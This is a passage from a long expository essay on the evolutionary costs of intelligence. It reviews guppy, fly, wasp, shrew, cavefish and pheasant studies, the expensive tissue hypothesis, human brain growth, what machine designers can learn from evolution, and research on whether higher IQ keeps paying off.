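A fish might make up for a smaller gut by eating more or digesting better. Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, tested both possibilities and found no reliable difference in either between large-brained and small-brained guppies. The result for appetite is less secure. Large-brained females ate an average of 46.7 pellets per feeding and small-brained females 37.4, but the numbers varied so much that the experiment could have missed a real difference of that size. The team also raised 72 newborn guppies in separate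 tanks for ten weeks. Large-brained females grew more slowly than small-brained ones, while males of both kinds grew at the same rate. The large-brained females had caught up by the age of two, but a young guppy's chance of survival depends heavily on its size.

Kotrschal and colleagues tested whether a larger brain helps guppies survive. They built six artificial streams and put 800 guppies in each, half with large brains and half with small ones. For six weeks there was no predator, and the few fish that disappeared were no more likely to have small brains than large ones. Then they added a pike cichlid, which hunts guppies, to each stream. Thirteen weeks later, 50.2% of large-brained females were still alive, compared with 43.6% of small-brained females. Among males, 38.3% of large-brained and 40.0% of small-brained fish survived, a difference that could be due to chance. Large-brained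 males are more colourful, which the biologists suggest made them easier for the predator to see.

The large-brained females' survival rate was 15% higher in relative terms. If surviving females bred once and the others never bred, this advantage would make up for a brood up to 13% smaller. The calculation is crude, because guppies breed repeatedly and the predator experiment didn't count births. Large-brained males had smaller guts and no survival advantage, though their brighter colours may attract more mates.

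### Objections to the learning tests

The biologists Healy and Rowe doubted that the card test had measured learning. They suggested that small-brained females might have eaten less during training and so had fewer chances to connect the symbols with food. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that the guppies got no other food and that every fish had eaten every day. Healy and Rowe also proposed that large-brained females might have been hungrier, because large brains need more energy, and so searched harder. In reply, Kotrschal and colleagues cited a check on 24 females that had found no reliable difference between large- and small-brained fish in how readily they ate an unfamiliar food.

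Another possibility was that large-brained fish prefer four symbols to two. The experimenters had tested untrained fish from the same lines and found no reliable preference. The probability of getting a difference at least as large by chance was 19% for untrained fish and 0.6% for trained fish. But a clear result in one group and an unclear one in the other don't prove that the groups differ, so a direct comparison would have been stronger evidence. The maze experiment with males is better evidence because the sex, task and reward were all different.

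Healy and Rowe also objected that the symbols changed size between training and testing. In training, each symbol in the group of four had half the area of each symbol in the group of two, while in the test all the symbols were the same size. Kotrschal and colleagues answered that this is a standard way to make fish respond to number instead of size. The size change might explain why fish failed the test, but not why one kind passed more often.

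The last objection was that large-brained fish have a larger optic tectum, the part of the brain that processes vision, and so might notice the symbols more easily. The reply was that selection had enlarged all brain regions in proportion, with no sign of a shift from smell towards sight. But the large-brained fish could still have processed everything they saw a little better, which would help in a visual test even if they learned no faster.

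Temperament could also matter, because a calm fish that explores readily may do better in many kinds of test. Large-brained guppies explore more and have a weaker hormonal response to stress. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014), in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, link larger brains with a bolder, more active personality.

Boussard and colleagues later gave 96 females a harder problem. Each fish learned to push aside a red or a yellow disc to reach food. The food switched to the other colour after every 30 trials, for ten reversals in all. A fish that grasped the pattern would need fewer trials to adjust each time, but neither kind of guppy improved in this way. Small-brained females chose correctly 93% of the time and large-brained females 98% by the last day of the original training, but these figures had fallen to 63% and 68% by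 the end of the tenth reversal.

Large-brained females did learn the new colour faster on average within each reversal, but they also made more mistakes on the first trial after a switch. Boussard and colleagues take these mistakes as a sign of better memory for the old colour, but they could also mean that the fish were slower to abandon a habit. So the extra neurons seem to have improved simple learning without giving the guppies a more general strategy.

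### Flies that had to remember

In the guppy experiment, researchers chose which families would breed by brain size alone, so a line could keep changing even if its fish became less healthy. Frederic Mery wanted learning to evolve in fruit flies only if its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. In *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), he created conditions in which flies that learned well would leave more offspring, and then let the flies compete.

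In each generation, about 150 flies spent three hours with two dishes of jelly, one made with orange juice and the other with pineapple. One dish also contained quinine, a bitter chemical that flies avoid. Mery then replaced both dishes with fresh ones, without quinine, for two more three-hour periods. The next generation came only from eggs laid in the last period on the fruit that had not been bitter. A fly that remembered which fruit to avoid would lay more of its eggs on the other one. The bitter fruit alternated between generations, so a fixed preference for orange or pineapple did not help. Control flies went through the same routine without quinine.

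After about 15 generations, the selected flies consistently avoided the fruit that had been bitter, even when it was apple or tomato, which their ancestors had never encountered in the experiment. A single 45-minute session with quinine changed where they laid their eggs, while control flies needed three to five sessions. After seven sessions, the control flies did just as well, so selection had made the flies learn faster but had not made them avoid the bitter fruit more completely after long training. The selected flies also remembered longer. They still avoided the fruit three hours after training, whereas the control flies had lost the effect within two.

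To look for a disadvantage in the selected lines, Mery put ten eggs from a selected or control line in a vial with ten eggs from a standard laboratory strain and counted the survivors. Larvae from the selected lines competed as well as control larvae when the vial held 125 milligrams of yeast, but worse when it held 50 or 25. Inbreeding could also have weakened the larvae, so Mery crossed the separate selected lines with each other, which should have restored any vigour lost to inbreeding. Larvae from these crosses competed just as poorly.

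The selected flies also had shorter lives. Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Ability and Longevity*, then tested the connection in the other direction, using flies that had been selected for long life. When young, these flies learned almost 40% less well than normal, though the difference disappeared with age. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that flies adapted to poor food also learned less well. These reverse tests make the trade-offs more believable, because an accident of breeding in one set of lines would be unlikely to produce the opposite change in a different set.

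Results from other fly studies are less consistent. In *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster*, Nepoux, Babin and colleagues (2015) crossed twelve inbred lines in every combination and found no genetic correlation between learning and tolerance of poor food or resistance to infection. With only twelve lines, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so they could have missed a moderate one. Selection for learning can also fail. *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory* reports that the flies' climbing changed instead.

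### The cost of having and the cost of using

Larvae from Mery's selected lines did worse when food was short, even though they had no bitter fruit to remember, so this is a standing cost. In *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) distinguish it from the *operating cost* of collecting, processing and storing information, and from the cost of being naive, which includes the time an animal takes and the mistakes it makes before it masters a task. A bumblebee, for example, has to practise before it can handle a new kind of flower efficiently.

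To measure the operating cost, they made flies learn every day for 24 days. Quinine made the pineapple food bitter one day and the orange food bitter the next, and at night the flies had only plain jelly with a little yeast. Other flies from the same lines were kept the same way but without quinine. From about the twelfth day, trained flies from the fast-learning lines laid fewer and fewer eggs compared with their untrained relatives. Daily training had no such effect on flies from the unselected lines, so the bitter taste alone can't explain the loss. Survival was about 70% in all groups.

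Energy is one possible explanation. Another is that the flies accumulated conflicting memories about orange and pineapple and became less able to decide where to lay eggs. Their learning also got worse in the second half of the experiment, while that of flies of the same age and lines without the daily training did not. Conflicting memories would explain this well, though tired or underfed flies might also learn badly.

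A high standing cost is a reason not to build a learner where there is seldom anything to learn, while an operating cost depends on how often the animal has to learn. In theory, learning is less useful when conditions change too quickly for old lessons to apply, and the fly results suggest that its operating cost also rises. But in another of Mery's experiments, flies evolved better learning even when conditions stayed the same from one generation to the next, presumably because their inborn preferences had not yet adapted to those conditions.

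### Wasps with no obvious loss

*Nasonia vitripennis* is a tiny wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. In *What are the costs of learning?*, Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019) studied lines selected for fast learning over ten generations. In each generation, females fed for an hour on pupae on blue or yellow paper. A day later they chose between the two colours, and those that picked the colour they had fed on became the parents of the next generation. Correct choices rose from about 62% to 67%.

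The biologists compared four selected lines of wasps with four control lines and found no reliable difference in lifespan, fat reserves, leg length, egg number or offspring. The selected wasps also lost memory no faster than the controls over the following five days.

But this does not show that fast learning is harmless to wasps. The selected wasps' estimated risk of dying at any given time was 22% higher, and the data were compatible with anything from 12% lower to 69% higher. The wasps in the lifespan test also had a steady supply of water and honey, whereas Mery's flies had competed less well only when food was short. The gain in learning was also modest, so any harm may have been too small to detect.

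Some evidence that fast learning has a disadvantage appeared after regular selection stopped. For the next 22 generations, the biologists left some of the selected lines alone and selected others only once every six or seven generations. Wasps from the occasionally selected lines then chose correctly about 12 percentage points more often than control wasps, compared with about 8 points for wasps from the lines left alone. Fast learning would have had no reason to fade if it had no disadvantage. Because it faded slowly, Liefting and colleagues infer that the disadvantage is small but constant. Only three lines of each kind remained for this comparison, and it doesn't show what the disadvantage was.

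### Whether the price comes from a shared budget

A limited supply of energy could explain these trade-offs, because energy an animal uses for its brain isn't available for its gut or eggs. Zwoinska and colleagues point out that a negative correlation between two traits can also arise because one gene affects both during development, or because past selection favoured particular combinations.

Insulin signalling, for example, responds to the food supply and helps to regulate growth, reproduction, immunity and learning. A genetic change in this system could improve learning and shorten life even if the two did not compete for energy. In their own experiment, Zwoinska and colleagues studied roundworms with a defect in a different system, which controls when genes are active. The worms tended to be worse at learning to avoid a smell, and they died sooner under stressful light. If learning and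 survival simply competed for energy, the poorer learners should have lived longer. But the decline in learning was only a trend, and the worms also developed faster, which competition for energy could explain.

How long the drawback of better learning lasts depends on its cause. If better learning uses energy that the body needs elsewhere, the drawback can shrink only if the animals evolve a more efficient brain or a way to get more food. If it comes from a gene that happens to affect two traits, another mutation might later separate them. Mery considers it unlikely that harmful genes merely lay close to the useful ones on the chromosome, because the original population was large and had bred freely for many generations. But that doesn't show what the fast-learning larvae were short of.

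### From laboratory lines to the best level

Flies and wasps responded quickly to selection for better learning, which suggests that ordinary populations already have the genetic variation needed to improve. Nepoux and colleagues list three possible reasons why a trait stays at a moderate level: no pressure to improve it, no useful genetic variation, or drawbacks that outweigh the benefits. The breeding experiments make a lack of variation unlikely. They support the idea that drawbacks limit learning, at least for these animals in these conditions, but they can't rule out that wild flies would gain little from learning faster.

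These experiments also can't show whether returns to intelligence diminish. That would take measurements at three or more levels, and the guppy tests of learning and survival compared only large-brained fish with small-brained ones. The best level in the wild also depends on the amount of food, the number of predators and how often an animal has to learn. Better learning can hurt one part of an animal's success while helping another. *The quick are the dead* reports that pheasants that were slow to reverse a learned association survived longer in the wild. It also cites male worms bred to learn smells, which died sooner but fathered more offspring.

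Brain size and learning ability did not always increase together in these experiments. The selected wasps learned faster than the control wasps, although their brains were no larger. The large-brained guppies did no better than the others at learning the first coloured disc. Leslie Aiello, an anthropologist who helped develop the expensive tissue hypothesis, told National Geographic, in *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, "I am a bit concerned with extending the conclusion beyond guppies." Large brains may have different drawbacks in other species, and Aiello wanted to see the experiment repeated in mammals such as mice.

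## Where evolution has added brain and where it has removed it

The common shrew's brain shrinks before winter and partly regrows in spring. The animal weighs about eight grams, neither hibernates nor migrates, and has fat reserves that last only four or five hours. A shrew born in summer reaches full size within weeks, shrinks in autumn, grows again in spring, breeds, and dies at little more than a year old.

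### Smaller brains for the winter

The brain mass of common shrews from southern Germany fell by an average of 21.4% between July and February, then rose by 17.0% by the following summer, according to *Cognitive skills of common shrews (Sorex araneus) vary with seasonal changes* (Lázaro, Hertel and colleagues, 2018). Brain volume changed less. *Profound seasonal changes in brain size and architecture in the common shrew* (Lázaro, Hertel and colleagues, 2018) reported a fall of 16.1% and a rise of 9.8%, which left adults about 8% below their first summer peak. Across the published studies of brain mass compiled in *Geographic patterns in seasonal changes of body mass, skull, and brain size* (Lázaro, Nováková and colleagues, 2021), the average loss was 21% and the average gain was 10%.

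The usual explanation is that a smaller shrew needs less food at a time when food is scarce. If so, its brain should also work less well in winter. To test this, Lázaro's team built a sand-covered arena with a hundred small wells, four of which held a mealworm pupa, and used two glow sticks as a landmark. Each shrew searched for the food ten times, entering from sides that varied in a fixed random order. The eight winter shrews took longer paths than the eight summer juveniles and seven spring adults. The seasons differed less clearly in search time, and by one standard criterion the statistical model that left season out was better.

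Each season's shrews were different animals, so forgetting the task can't explain the longer winter paths. But winter shrews differ from summer ones in more than their brains, and hunger or caution could also lengthen a path. The brain changes also don't fully match the changes in performance. The neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that combines information from the senses, shrank by 27.7% and hardly regrew, yet spring adults found the food about as efficiently as juveniles. The hippocampus, which handles spatial memory, shrank by 9.5% and regrew by 8.4%, which matches performance better.

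Starvation is an unlikely cause of the shrinkage. Baldoni, Raptis and colleagues (2025), in *Captivity alters behaviour but not seasonal brain size change*, fed captive shrews every day in an outdoor aviary, and their brains shrank about as much as those of wild shrews, though only seven captives lived long enough for the winter scans. Baldoni, Reisert and colleagues (2025), in *Programmed seasonal brain shrinkage in the common shrew via water loss*, found a 9% loss of volume on brain scans. The brain cells had lost water and become smaller, but their number stayed the same.

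It is harder to say whether the smaller brain saves much energy, because the whole animal shrinks. Schaeffer, O'Mara and colleagues (2020), in *Metabolic rate in common shrews is unaffected by temperature*, measured how much oxygen shrews used outdoors in each season. Winter shrews used less, but body mass explained the difference, and braincase height explained nothing more. The smaller brain could still save some energy. A shrew's brain weighs roughly a quarter of a gram, so the saving from losing a fifth of it would be very hard to detect in twenty animals.

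Other evidence makes it plausible that the shrinkage is an adaptation. Shrews' braincases shrink more towards the north-east of Europe, where winters are harsher, although brain mass shows no such trend. *Seasonal and comparative evidence of adaptive gene expression* (Thomas, Richter and colleagues, 2025) compared gene activity in the hypothalamus, a region that regulates energy use, across shrews and fifteen other mammals. It found 222 genes whose activity had shifted upwards in the shrew, some of them involved in appetite and metabolism. Weasels are only distantly related to shrews, but they are also small, short-lived hunters that stay active all year. *Profound seasonal shrinking and regrowth of the ossified braincase* (Dechmann, LaPoint and colleagues, 2017) reports that weasels' braincases become 15.5% shallower by spring, after which males' braincases regrow by 8.3% and females' don't.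 Still, nobody has shown directly that a shrew with a smaller brain is more likely to survive the winter.

### Fish without light

Some populations of the Mexican tetra, a river fish, became trapped in caves and evolved to be blind and pale. River and cave fish can still interbreed, so biologists can compare them almost as if they were one population before and after the move. For *An Adult Brain Atlas Reveals Broad Neuroanatomical Changes in Independently Evolved Populations*, Loomis, Peuß and colleagues (2019) cut the brains of river fish and fish from three caves into hundreds of slices and rebuilt them on a computer. Adjusted for body length, the optic tectum, which processes vision, was 36.7% smaller in Pachón cave fish than in river fish, 56.5% smaller in Molino fish and 76.2% smaller in Tinaja fish.

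These percentages are rough, because each is based on two cave fish and two river fish. The cave fish also had a hypothalamus 85% to 263% larger than that of river fish, and their brains were not consistently smaller overall. So the atlas is better evidence about which parts of a brain are worth having in the dark than about how large a fish's brain should be.

The eyes and optic tectum use 15% of resting metabolism in a one-gram fish and 5% in an 8.5-gram fish, according to *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*. Besides losing their eyes, cavefish save energy by not raising their metabolism during the day. In *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism*, Moran, Softley and Warrant (2014) found that river fish use more oxygen by day, even in constant darkness, whereas cavefish do not, which gives cavefish an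 energy saving of 27%.

But biologists disagree about whether the caves are short of food. *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* notes that Breder, perhaps the most experienced observer of these fish in caves, doubted that food was scarce, though conditions may have been different when the fish first arrived. Another possibility is that the fish lost their eyes without any selection against them, because mutations that damage sight do no harm in the dark and can accumulate by chance. *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression* supports a third explanation, that selection favoured organs that sense movement in the water and the eyes shrank as a side effect.

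The decline of vision in three separate caves could be due to chance, because random mutations are far more likely to damage an eye than to improve one. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the growth of the hypothalamus in all three.

### Pheasants, predators and flexible minds

The pheasants in *The quick are the dead* were raised in captivity from chicks, tested at four to five weeks old and released at ten weeks into a pen open to the sky. In one year, the birds had to learn that mealworms were in the wells furthest from the door, and then that they were in the nearest. In the other year, the food moved from blue-bordered wells to green-bordered ones. Sixty days after release, 76 of the 154 birds were alive. The survivors had been about 30% slower than the others to reverse what they had learned.

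The effect was about the same size in both years but was statistically significant on its own only in the first. That year, the experimenters assumed that a bird had died once it stopped appearing on their cameras, though radio tags suggested that few birds left the area. The score is also hard to interpret. It is the share of correct choices among a bird's last fifteen minus the share among its first fifteen. A bird that had barely learned the first rule would make fewer mistakes at the start of the second, so it would have less room to improve.

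If the effect is real, boldness might explain it, although exploration scores did not predict survival. Quick reversers explored more as chicks, and exploring takes a young pheasant away from safety. Flexibility may also have been of little use on a farm where feeders always held grain, and a bird that stuck to one feeder may have met fewer foxes. Learning the first rule quickly went with better survival in heavy birds and worse survival in light ones, so the benefit of learning may depend on the bird's body.

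Predators may also favour larger brains. For *Divergence in brain size and brain region volumes across wild guppy populations* (2022), Reyes, Bittar and colleagues collected 360 guppies from 18 places in Colombia, where people have been introducing the fish since the 1930s. Guppies tended to have larger brains for their length where there were more kinds of predator. Compared with guppies in still water, those in rivers and streams had a larger optic tectum and a larger telencephalon, which is involved in decisions and spatial memory.

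This agrees with the results from artificial streams, where large-brained female guppies from the selection lines survived better. But the pattern could have other causes. Guppies that grow up around predators can develop larger brains without any genetic change, and differences in food or water could affect both brains and predators. Reyes and colleagues counted the kinds of predator instead of measuring how many guppies the predators ate. Wild populations, unlike the laboratory lines, also differed in the proportions of their brains, so brain size alone doesn't capture everything that changed.

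### What a human brain costs

Among primates, the largest known increase in brain size relative to body size happened in our own lineage. In *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis* (1995), Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler calculated that a 65-kilogram man's brain, which weighs 1.3 kilograms, or 2% of his body, uses 14.6 watts, or 16% of his energy at rest. Other estimates are closer to 20%. Kuzawa and colleagues estimated in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (2014) that at around the age of five, the brain uses energy equal to 66% of the body's resting metabolic rate. Children also grow most slowly at about that age, which suggests that the brain and body compete for energy.

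Aiello and Wheeler noticed that people nevertheless use about as much energy at rest as other mammals of their size. Something else had to be cheaper. They estimated that a typical primate of 65 kilograms would have a brain 0.85 kilograms lighter than ours and a gut 0.78 kilograms heavier. At 11.2 watts per kilogram of brain and 12.2 watts per kilogram of gut, the two differences cancel:

$$0.85 \times 11.2 \approx 0.78 \times 12.2 \approx 9.5 \text{ watts}$$

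They concluded that our ancestors could fuel larger brains because richer food, such as meat, let them manage with smaller guts. The match is striking, but it concerns one species, and a rich diet could have shrunk the gut whether or not the brain needed the energy.

Comparisons across species give mixed evidence that larger brains come with smaller guts. In *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* (2015), Tsuboi and colleagues found this pattern among 73 species of cichlid fish from Lake Tanganyika. Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler found no such relation among 100 species of mammal, including 23 primates, after subtracting body fat from body weight (*Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, 2011). Earlier studies that used total weight could have mistaken lean animals for large-brained ones. The mammals with larger brains did carry less fat, perhaps because fat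 and intelligence are alternative protections against starvation. Isler and van Schaik had earlier found that birds with larger brains had smaller flight muscles, but they also saw no sign of a trade-off with the gut.

An animal can also take in more energy. Pontzer and colleagues measured the total energy people and apes use each day in *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history* (2016). Allowing for body size, people used about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees, which is more than enough to run the whole brain. This weakens the original argument, which assumed that total energy use was fixed. Overall, there is good evidence that brains use a lot of energy, but poor evidence that a smaller gut always offsets it.

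### Whether people are near the best level

In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig ask why evolution has not given us more intelligence if it is so useful. They argue that the human mind is a balance between competing demands, so improving one ability will often do harm. They divide the harm into two kinds.

A *within-task trade-off* means that too much of an ability worsens performance on the task it is supposed to help. The main example is attention, where performance rises with focus up to a point and then falls. Stimulant drugs such as Ritalin tend to help people who concentrate poorly, but can make people who already concentrate well perform worse. A driver needs enough focus to watch the road, but one who focuses completely on a single car can miss a child on the pavement.

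Part of the drug result may be an artefact. People who score unusually badly on one day tend to do better on the next, and people who score unusually well tend to do worse, whether or not they take a drug. A comparison with a placebo can correct for this, but only if the study is large enough. More importantly, even if performance peaks at a certain level of focus, that doesn't imply a peak in intelligence, because intelligence includes the ability to choose the right level of focus. A driver who could narrow or widen their attention at the right moments would outperform someone with any fixed amount of focus.

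In a *between-task trade-off*, getting better at one task makes a person worse at another. Hills and Hertwig point to people who remember too much. After a trauma, a vivid memory that won't fade can be disabling. A woman known as AJ, who could recall almost every day of her life since her teens, told the psychologists who studied her that the memories were "non-stop, uncontrollable and totally exhausting". These cases show that a stronger memory can hurt, but they are rare, and psychologists heard about them because they were so unusual. In general, people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others too. If improving one ability usually weakened another, we would expect the opposite.

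Their most disputed example is a proposal by Cochran, Hardy and Harpending that selection for intelligence among Ashkenazi Jews made inherited diseases such as Tay-Sachs more common. Many geneticists see no need for this explanation, because the population descends from few founders and chance alone can make harmful genes common in such a group. Nobody has shown that carriers of these genes are more intelligent than relatives without them.

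The average person may also be less intelligent than would be best, even for survival and reproduction. In *The Evolutionary Genetics of Personality* (2007), Penke, Denissen and Miller suggest that people differ in intelligence largely because new, slightly harmful mutations appear faster than selection can remove them. If they are right, a person with fewer of these mutations could be more intelligent without any trade-off.

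### Three million years of growth

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky draws nearly the opposite lesson from human evolution. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a paper mainly about machines that use their intelligence to improve themselves, he considers how the brains of our ancestors and their relatives grew from about 450 cubic centimetres three million years ago to an average of about 1,350 in humans today. Larger brains need more food and make births more dangerous, so selection would have reversed each enlargement unless its benefits outweighed these disadvantages. Yudkowsky reads the sustained growth as a sign that the marginal return on brain size, measured in surviving offspring, rose over time. One possible reason is that an additional neuron is more useful in a better-organised brain.

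The logarithmic curve used earlier helps show how much we can conclude from the growth itself. A brain of size $x$ has a benefit of $v \log x$ and a cost of $cx$, so its marginal return is $v/x$ and the best size is $v/c$. The brain could triple in at least three ways. The table gives costs and returns relative to the original cost of one unit.

| Why the brain triples | Marginal return at 450 cm³, at the start | Marginal return at 450 cm³, at the end | Marginal return at 1,350 cm³, at the end |
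|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence becomes three times as valuable | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Brain tissue becomes two-thirds cheaper | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| The best size was 1,350 all along, and evolution was slow to reach it | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The marginal return at a given size rises only in the first row, and even there each further unit adds less than the one before. We can't tell from growth alone which row is right.

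The third row is the least likely. Three million years is about 120,000 generations, so tripling brain size required an average increase of only 0.0009% per generation. The guppy lines differed by 9% after two generations. If hominids had spent all that time far below the best size, where an extra unit of brain brought up to three times as much benefit as harm, their brains should have grown much faster, unless the useful mutations were extremely rare. They were probably close to the best size most of the time, and that size kept rising.

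The factors in the first two rows probably both contributed. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel calculated in 2012 that an ape with our body and brain would have to spend more than nine hours a day eating raw food, so cooking could have removed a serious limit on brain size. But firm evidence of controlled fire is only about a million years old, and brains had been growing for long before that. *How our ancestors broke through the gray ceiling* (Isler and van Schaik, 2012) proposes that help with feeding the young removed another limit. It argues that large-brained apes breed so slowly that, without this help, a population with brains above about 600 to 700 cubic centimetres could not maintain its numbers.

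Better tools, language and cleverer rivals could all have made a good brain more valuable. González-Forero and Gardner (2018) tried to separate these influences by modelling how a woman would best divide her energy between brain, body and reproduction under different challenges. The model best matched real human brain and body sizes when 60% of the challenges came from the physical environment, 30% from cooperating with others and 10% from competition between groups. Competition between individuals did not produce large brains in the model. This counts against the idea that competition with cleverer rivals alone drove brain growth, although the result depends on how the model converts brain tissue into skill.

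Brains did not grow in every branch of the human family. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of roughly 430 cubic centimetres. If it descended from *Homo erectus*, as many researchers think, its lineage's brains shrank by about half. If it descended from an earlier and smaller species, they had stayed small. In either case, a larger brain was not a net advantage everywhere. We describe human brain evolution as steady growth partly because brains did grow in our own branch.

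Brain size stopped growing even in our own lineage. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz report in *The evolution of modern human brain shape* (2018) that skulls from 300,000 years ago already had room for a brain as large as ours, though the brain's shape kept changing. Hills and Hertwig's balance fits this halt well, and Yudkowsky's reading fits the rise before it, at least if part of the rise came from higher benefits. The two are compatible because a lineage can stay close to the best level while that level rises. The present human level is therefore best only for particular costs and circumstances, and is not evidence of a ceiling on useful intelligence.

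### What a designer can learn from evolution

A designer whose costs and circumstances differ from an animal's needs to know when to copy evolution. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg offer a test they call the *evolutionary heuristic*. Anyone who proposes to improve the human body or mind should first ask why we have not already evolved that way. If there is no good answer, the proposal probably has a hidden drawback. They list three kinds of good answer: the trade-offs have changed since we evolved, our values differ from evolutionary fitness, or evolution could not reach the better design.

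Calories are the simplest case of a changed trade-off. At 14.6 watts, a brain uses about 300 kilocalories a day. A brain 10% larger, working at the same rate, would need another 30, or about a third of a banana. That could matter to a forager in a famine, but it is trivial for most people in rich countries today. If food was what kept brains from growing, the limit has largely gone. A larger brain is now easier to feed, but we can't infer from this how much cleverer its owner would be.

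The birth canal is a more complicated case because researchers disagree about whether it limits the size of a baby's head. On the traditional view it does, because the mother's pelvis has to stay narrow enough for walking. Caesarean sections, which now account for about a fifth of births worldwide, would then remove the limit. In *Cliff-edge model of obstetric selection in humans* (2016), Mitteroecker and colleagues predicted that the operation has already made babies too large for the birth canal 10% to 20% more common, because mothers and babies survive who would once have died. But Dunsworth and colleagues argued in 2012 that birth happens when the fetus begins to need more energy than the mother can supply. If that is the real limit, Caesareans don't remove it. The heuristic is therefore only as reliable as our knowledge of the original trade-off.

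The second kind of answer applies whenever people want something other than descendants. The large-brained guppies had fewer young, which is a disadvantage in evolution but wouldn't matter to someone who wanted a fish that could count. Many people would gladly accept a sharper mind even if it meant having fewer children. Such a difference in values can also favour less intelligence. If cunning helped our ancestors cheat their neighbours, evolution may have given us more of it than a decent society would choose.

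Evolution could not reach some designs, because every change has to begin with an existing animal and be useful, or at least harmless, at each step. Nerve signals travel at about 100 metres per second at best, and no series of small improvements has turned nerves into copper wire. Animals also can't copy what they have learned into their young, so each fruit fly or bumblebee starts out naive and makes the same mistakes again. An engineer can train one system and copy it a million times, which makes the training cost per copy tiny. It may therefore be well worth training a machine in abilities that would never be worth learning in a single short life.

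All three answers apply to machines, although Bostrom and Sandberg devised their heuristic for changes to human beings. A computer doesn't have to fit through a birth canal or save energy by having a smaller gut, and its owner doesn't need it to reproduce. It has other costs, such as electricity. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, draws up to 700 watts, as much as 48 human brains, and large systems use thousands of such chips. The size at which human brains stopped growing is therefore a poor guide to how capable a machine should be.

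Evolution is more useful to a designer deciding where intelligence belongs. The shrew's brain shrinks in winter because food is scarce, so an engineer with cheap electricity has little reason to imitate it. There is more reason to imitate the cavefish's small optic tectum, because processing images is useless where there is no light, however little energy it takes. An inspection robot for a dark, flooded pipe needs either a lamp or a sense other than vision.

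## Whether higher ability keeps paying for people

Higher intelligence apparently keeps bringing advantages in life, even among people who are already clever. *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, by the psychologist Stewart-Williams, describes the opposite view, known as the *threshold hypothesis*, as well loved but apparently false. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell took this view in his bestseller *Outliers* (2008). He wrote that IQ points beyond about 120, a score that about one person in eleven exceeds, don't seem to bring any measurable advantage in the real world.

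Gladwell claimed that the benefits of intelligence plateau, but the psychologist he cited, Arthur Jensen, had described diminishing returns. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) point out in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* that Jensen wrote only that a 30-point IQ difference matters more between 70 and 100 than between 130 and 160. J. P. Guilford had proposed something similar in 1967, arguing that intelligence affects creativity less at high levels than at low ones. Some psychologists go further than Gladwell and suspect that very high intelligence can be a handicap.

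### Straight lines and bends

Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) ran the largest test of these ideas in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* They used four long-running surveys in the United States and Britain, with 48,558 participants in total. Each survey measured ability in youth and then recorded how people fared in education, work, health and social life. For each outcome, the psychologists fitted a straight line and then added a squared term, which lets the line bend.

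Brown and colleagues judged each model by $R^2$, the share of the differences between people in an outcome that the model accounts for. Straight-line models accounted for between 0.2% and 25.6% of these differences, depending on the outcome. Adding a squared term, which lets the line curve, raised that share by 0.1 percentage points on average. Most of the outcomes improved with ability, and they found no threshold beyond which more ability stopped helping and no disadvantage at the top.

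An addition of 0.1 points sounds decisive, but a squared term would add very little even if Gladwell were right. Suppose a benefit rises in a straight line up to an IQ of 120 and then stops completely, and that a straight line fitted to everyone accounts for 10% of the differences in outcome. Adding a squared term would raise this only to about 10.16%, because so few people are on the flat part. Those few would notice, though. Someone with an IQ of 140 would end up almost half a standard deviation below where they would have been if the benefit had kept growing. (A *standard deviation* is the usual measure of how widely a quantity varies. For IQ it is 15 points.)

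Czerwiński, Konarski and Atroszko (2025) make a related criticism in *Lack of measurement invariance in mental health assessment across intelligence levels*. Brown and colleagues treated additions below one percentage point as too small to matter, but a bend that affects only the ablest people will rarely reach that size. The stronger part of Brown and colleagues' case is that the larger bends they found did not recur in other surveys or in later rounds of the same survey, whereas a real plateau at 120 should have bent the line the same way each time.

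Ganzach, Gotlibobski and colleagues (2013), in *General Mental Ability and pay*, had already found diminishing returns to ability in one of the four surveys. They studied the hourly pay of 4,591 Americans working full time in 1993. In their equation, for a job of average complexity, going from an IQ of about 100 to 115 raises pay by 12%, and going from 115 to 130 raises it by another 5%. In a job one standard deviation more complex than average, the same two steps raise pay by 18% and 11%.

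These are clear diminishing returns, but they depend on how the equation is set up. When Ganzach and colleagues left out the term that lets ability matter more in complex jobs, the bend shrank to a third of its size and could have been due to chance. They also compared people in jobs of equal complexity, which leaves out one of the main ways ability pays: getting people into more complex jobs.

Personal finances show a pattern similar to Brown and colleagues' results. Gladstone and Barrett (2023), in *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*, compared the test scores of 5,858 British ten-year-olds with their finances in their forties. Most financial measures rose or fell steadily with ability. Debt was an exception, because people in the middle of the ability range used more credit than people at either end, though owing less is hardly a disadvantage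 for the most able.

### Within the top one percent

A better way to test for a threshold is to study only people far above it. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed Americans who scored in the top 1% for their age by age 13. The top 1% starts at an IQ of about 135, so if Gladwell were right, differences within this group shouldn't matter.

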